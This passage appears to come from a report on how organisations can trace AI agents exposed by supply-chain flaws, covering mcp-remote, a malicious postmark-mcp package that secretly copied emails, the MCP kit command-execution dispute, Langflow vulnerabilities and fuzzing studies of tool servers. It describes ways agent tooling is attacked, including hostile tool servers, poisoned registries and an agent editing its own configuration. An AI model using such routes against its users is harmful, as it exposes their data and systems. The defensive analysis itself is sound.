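| 10 December | The original flaw | 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | Another flaw that let attackers run code | 2.16.0 |
| 18 December | A flaw that could put a system out of service | 2.17.0 |
| 28 December | A flaw open to anyone who could edit Log4j's settings | 2.17.1 |

A team that had every copy on 2.15.0 by 13 December had to start again the next day. That means repeating a search with a different version number if there is a current record of versions, or asking every team and vendor again if there isn't.

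The Cyber Safety Review Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, and it recommended that others build an accurate inventory. This is decent evidence for keeping a registry, but those organisations also had more technical resources and well-practised procedures, so it's hard to tell how much the inventory helped. Few organisations responded that well. The board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

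A registry of agents and tools alone would have missed Log4j, because it was a package inside other software.

### mcp-remote

A flaw in `mcp-remote` should have been much easier to trace, because the advisory named one package and an exact range of versions. `mcp-remote` is a small program that passes messages between an agent's application and a tool server on another computer. People installed it because many applications, including Claude Desktop, could at first use only tool servers on the same machine.

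JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reported that a flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, lets a malicious tool server run commands on a computer that connects to it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 have the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. On Windows, the attacker could run any command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog's researchers could start programs but had limited control over what those programs did.

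Users were at risk only if they ran an affected version and the program connected either to an untrusted server or without encryption while an attacker on the same network intercepted the traffic. The attack happened during the connection, before the model had called any tool, so an empty log of tool calls would not rule it out.

A registry of tools and tool servers could easily miss this flaw. Suppose the expenses agent runs on an employee's laptop and uses `mcp-remote` to reach the company's document server. The registry might link the agent to the server but leave out `mcp-remote`, which few people would think of as a tool. The document server's bill of materials wouldn't include it either, because `mcp-remote` runs on the laptop.

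The best record of `mcp-remote` use is the configuration file on each laptop. JFrog's published sample lists `mcp-remote` and the remote server's address but no version. A scan of such files would show which applications use `mcp-remote`, but someone would still have to check which version each laptop runs.

The addresses help in deciding where to start. One that begins with `http` instead of `https` means the connection is unencrypted, and one outside the company may lead to a server that nobody has vetted. Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop have since added support for connecting to remote servers directly, but a leftover entry could still start `mcp-remote` whenever the application opens.

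### postmark-mcp

In the `mcp-remote` case, the danger came from failing to update. With `postmark-mcp`, the update was the danger.

Postmark is a service for sending email, and `postmark-mcp` was a package that let agents use it. According to Koi, the security company that reported the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, contained one extra line of code that secretly copied every email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include invoices, internal memos and password resets.

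A review of an email agent in August 2025 would have found nothing wrong with `postmark-mcp`, because the malicious version had not yet been released. An entry in a registry of approved tools would have been just as reassuring, and if it didn't name a version, it would also have covered the malicious release.

The two cases give opposite answers to the question of whether to pin a version:

| | `mcp-remote` | `postmark-mcp` |
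|---|---|---|
| Versions with the problem | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 1.0.16 onwards |
| Pinning an older version | Would probably have kept the flaw | Would have kept the malicious code out |
| Installing the latest version | Removes the flaw | Would have installed the malicious code |
| How the warning identifies it | CVE number, package and versions | Package and versions |

A company can get most of the benefit of both policies by pinning every version and reviewing each update before installing it. But the review has to go beyond an ordinary test, because the malicious version still sent emails correctly and would have passed one.

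The malicious package had the same name as Postmark's own project, `postmark-mcp`, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the two were separate. Koi says the developer copied Postmark's code and published it under that name on npm, a public source of JavaScript packages. A registry that recorded only the name would not distinguish between them, so someone might check Postmark's clean code and mistakenly clear every agent on the list. A package URL avoids this because it includes the package's source.

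When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That stopped new downloads but left installed copies running, and there was no fixed version to install. A company that had recorded the package in its bindings could find those copies. It could also search its outgoing email for messages copied to the developer's address, which would reveal unregistered agents. The dates in the bindings would then help it identify which emails had leaked and which passwords in them needed changing.

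Nobody knows how many organisations were affected. Koi guessed about 300, assuming that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 total downloads before the package was removed. These download figures don't count users, and both can be right only if nearly all the downloads came in about a week.

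### A shared design that may not be a flaw

The warnings about `mcp-remote` and `postmark-mcp` named a package and a version. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a problem that an organisation can't look up by package or version.

MCP lets an agent's application start a tool server on its own machine. To do so, the application gives a command to one of the official MCP development kits, which runs it. OX Security, which sells security software, says the kits will run any command they receive, even one that doesn't start a tool server. If a product lets outsiders influence the command, they may be able to take over the machine. OX Security calls this a critical vulnerability in the kits and says it affects up to 200,000 instances, including more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

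The 200,000 is an upper limit, and OX Security's summary doesn't show how the company calculated it. It isn't a count of exposed agents, because a program can contain the same kit but always start the same tool server with a command fixed in its code, which an outsider can't change.

Anthropic disagrees that this is a vulnerability. According to OX Security, the company called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for checking the commands they pass to the kit. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic as saying that the behaviour "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Because Anthropic mentioned a file change, it may have been referring to one kind of attack, in which an agent edits its own configuration file, rather than to the whole design. LangChain, whose agent-building software passes commands to the kit, also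 told OX Security that the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution when starting servers this way.

Anthropic has a reasonable case, since the function is meant to start programs, and letting a stranger choose which ones is dangerous in any language. But the user's permission protects people only if the product asks for it. OX Security lists five coding applications as vulnerable and says Windsurf was the only one an attacker could exploit without any action by the user. That gives Anthropic's argument some support for the other four. The argument doesn't hold for a web server that accepts settings from strangers, because no user is there to refuse.

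OX Security also makes a good argument for changing the kits, whoever is to blame. A technical companion to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests limiting users to commands the developer has approved, or making developers switch on a setting labelled as unsafe. Either change would make the mistake harder to repeat. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, also thought the underlying technology needed fixing.

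### Why the CVE search fails

The disagreement makes the problem harder to trace. OX Security lists CVE entries for ten products built on the kits but none for the design they share, so a scanner that compares a kit's version with public advisories will not report the problem.

Searching for the ten products doesn't solve this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that more than 200 open-source projects could be affected, and some products that OX Security says it successfully attacked, such as Langflow and Flowise, aren't among the ten. A company's own agents will probably never have a CVE entry, because CVEs are rarely assigned to software that nobody else uses. The list also gives CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz. That may be a typo, but someone searching by that number could find the wrong software.

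The company could instead search for the risky design itself:

| Search | What it would find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the kit with a CVE for this problem | Nothing | Misses every exposed agent |
| The ten products with CVEs | Agents that use those products | Misses other products and the company's own code |
| Every component that contains the kit | A large share of agents that use MCP | Doesn't separate dangerous uses from safe ones |
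| Components that let someone change the startup command | Agents with the risky design | Requires access to code and settings |

The last search is the most useful, but few registries could support it today. Each record would have to show which command starts the local tool server and who can change that command. The company could collect this information by searching its code, starting with products reachable from the internet.

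The company should give the problem an internal identifier so that findings from different teams end up in one place. A VEX statement has to name a vulnerability, so the identifier also lets the company record "not affected" for an agent with a fixed command without first settling the argument between OX Security and Anthropic.

Command filters are weak evidence that an agent is unaffected. Flowise's developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, but OX Security bypassed the restriction in one step.

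A tool's listing in a public registry is weak evidence that it is safe. OX Security tried to add a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries and succeeded in nine.

### Langflow, a platform that runs agents

Langflow is an open-source platform, owned by IBM, where people build and run agents by connecting blocks on a screen. A flaw in Langflow can affect agents even if none of their tools are flawed.

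*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes IBM's 28 October 2026 bulletin on flaws in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, which only version 1.13.0 fixes. One of the two critical flaws gave administrator access to visitors who had not logged in, and the other let attackers run code on the server through Langflow's MCP features. By early November, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack that used these flaws, though criminals had used an earlier Langflow flaw in ransomware attacks.

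Every agent on an affected server was exposed, whatever tools it used. An attacker who controlled the server could change an agent's instructions or take the keys and passwords stored there. Any agent elsewhere that called a Langflow workflow as a tool was indirectly exposed.

To find these agents, a registry must link each agent to where it runs, and the search must treat that link like any other "uses" link. A registry that records only the tools an agent calls would miss them, as would a search of the tools' packages, since Langflow isn't inside the tools.

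Langflow probably has the best list of its agents, including those that staff built without registering them. But an attacker with administrator access could have altered that list. If there are signs of an attack, the company should compare it with a backup made before the affected server was open to attack.

The company would also have to find every copy of Langflow. OX Security notes that Langflow's developers designed it for local use, so some copies will be on employees' computers. OX Security also found more than 915 publicly accessible copies through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The company could run the same kind of search on its own addresses to find servers missing from its registry.

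Users who had installed an earlier fix could still be vulnerable. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* had already warned of other flaws in how the platform handled MCP, and AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* told users to install version 1.11.0 or later. Anyone who followed that advice and stopped at 1.11.0 was again running an affected version in October. According to Trent, the login flaw resulted from an incomplete fix, in which developers had shortened how long an anonymous visitor's access lasted but had not stopped visitors from getting it.

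Trent adds that IBM listed no temporary workaround, and that staff could lock themselves out if they upgraded without preparing their accounts first. Cutting off outside access would reduce the risk in the meantime but not eliminate it. The bulletin also covers a flaw that let someone with an ordinary account run commands on the server.

### How common are flaws in tool servers?

These cases became known because they were serious or unusual, so they don't show how often tool servers have flaws. Two reviews of larger groups of servers give very different impressions.

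Akamai, a company that sells internet security services, examined about 300 "official" MCP servers with an automated tool that used AI. It looked at how they check users' identities and permissions, and how they send commands to the systems behind them. It reported flaws in three, all of which connect agents to databases:

- Apache Doris MCP, version 0.6 and earlier, let an attacker add commands to a database query. Apache has released a fix.
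- Apache Pinot MCP, version 1.1.0 and earlier, accepted queries from anyone who could reach it over the network.
- Alibaba RDS MCP, in every version, could reveal information about a database's structure to anyone who could reach the server. Alibaba decided not to fix it.

Finding flaws in three of 300 servers doesn't establish that 1% of servers have flaws. Akamai doesn't define "official" or say how many flaws its tool might have missed, and it calls the three servers examples of a broader problem.

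A registry would need to treat the three differently. For Doris, the version number is enough. For Pinot, the record should also show whether someone has switched on the optional login requirement that the developer, StarTree, added. Switching it on reduces the danger, but Akamai says the code still has a weakness in how the server checks queries. For Alibaba's server, updating won't take any agent off the list, so the company using it has to restrict access to the server or replace it.

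The CVE numbers also came after the fixes. Apache fixed the Doris flaw eight days before it had a number. StarTree added the login option in October 2025, but the Pinot flaw's number dates from 2026. A company that searched only for CVEs could have missed both fixes when they came out.

The second review found flaws in a much larger share of servers. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested tools by fuzzing, which means sending a program many unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. Ordinary fuzzers mostly look for crashes, but a file tool can open a forbidden file without crashing. ToFu therefore uses a language model to read each tool's description and choose suitable checks. For example, if a tool takes the path of a file in one folder, ToFu checks whether the tool will also open files outside that folder. The checks are ordinary code, so the model doesn't decide whether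 a tool has failed.

The researchers found 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 of 273 servers, or 43% of the servers. They selected the servers like this:

| Stage | Records or projects left |
|---|---|
| Records in an existing collection, MCPCorpus | 13,875 |
| On GitHub with at least ten stars, after removing archived projects, client programs and duplicates | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
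| Available to download and offering at least one tool | 1,404 |
| Able to run at least one tool in the test | 417 |
| At least one call succeeded | 273 |

The tested servers aren't a random sample, because many others dropped out for needing a password or an outside service, which is probably true of many servers that companies use. If none of the other 1,131 servers that offered tools had a bug, the share with a bug would be about 8%. There are no test results for those servers, so the true share could also be higher than 43%.

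The share of tools with a bug is uncertain too. The 273 servers offer 3,405 tools, so the 343 with a bug are about 10%, but the researchers couldn't run all of them. In a later test of the same servers, they could run 1,507. If the main test ran about as many, about 23% of the tools it ran had a bug.

Most of the bugs are much less serious than the Langflow flaws:

| Type of bug | Number | What can happen |
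|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns harmful text without making it safe |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool opens files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An attacker adds misleading text to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts an address it shouldn't |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data it should keep private |
| Command injection | 3 | An attacker runs commands on the machine |
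| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file |

Only three of the 253 flaws let an attacker run commands, while two-thirds are reflected output or log injection. Log injection still matters for tracing because responders use logs to work out which agents called a flawed tool.

Ananto and colleagues manually checked the 508 possible bugs that ToFu reported, rejecting 103 as harmless and merging 152 duplicates. On one media-processing server, ten reports came from a single bug, so a warning about one tool may apply to others on the same server.

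The results assume that an attacker can choose what the model sends to a tool. That is reasonable for an agent that reads untrusted content, but an attacker may not be able to reach every bug in every deployment. The tests can also miss bugs. In three runs on the same servers, ToFu reported about 430 possible bugs each time, but only 342 appeared in all three.

Testing is itself risky. Four servers affected the researchers' computer during the tests, and one of them deleted files outside its own folder. A company that fuzzes its tools should use an isolated machine with no real data.

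The 1% and 43% figures are compatible because the two reviews looked for different problems in different groups of servers. Neither review counted the agents that used the servers, so the reviews can't show how many agents a typical flaw would expose.

### How long does it take to find the agents?

None of the reports on these flaws gives the time an organisation took to find its exposed agents, though they include some developers' response times. StarTree added its login option two weeks after Akamai first made contact, and Apache fixed Doris in 33 days. Langflow's developers took 66 days to acknowledge OX Security's report directly. These delays affect how long users stay exposed, but don't show how quickly users can find a flawed component once they know about the flaw.

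Trent says software bills of materials can cut the time it takes to find vulnerable machines from days to minutes. That is plausible if the records are complete and current, but Trent gives no measurements.

One US department spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, but this doesn't show whether a better inventory saves time, because there is no matching figure from a similar department that had one. A fair comparison would also have to count the components each department missed, since an incomplete search can take less time.
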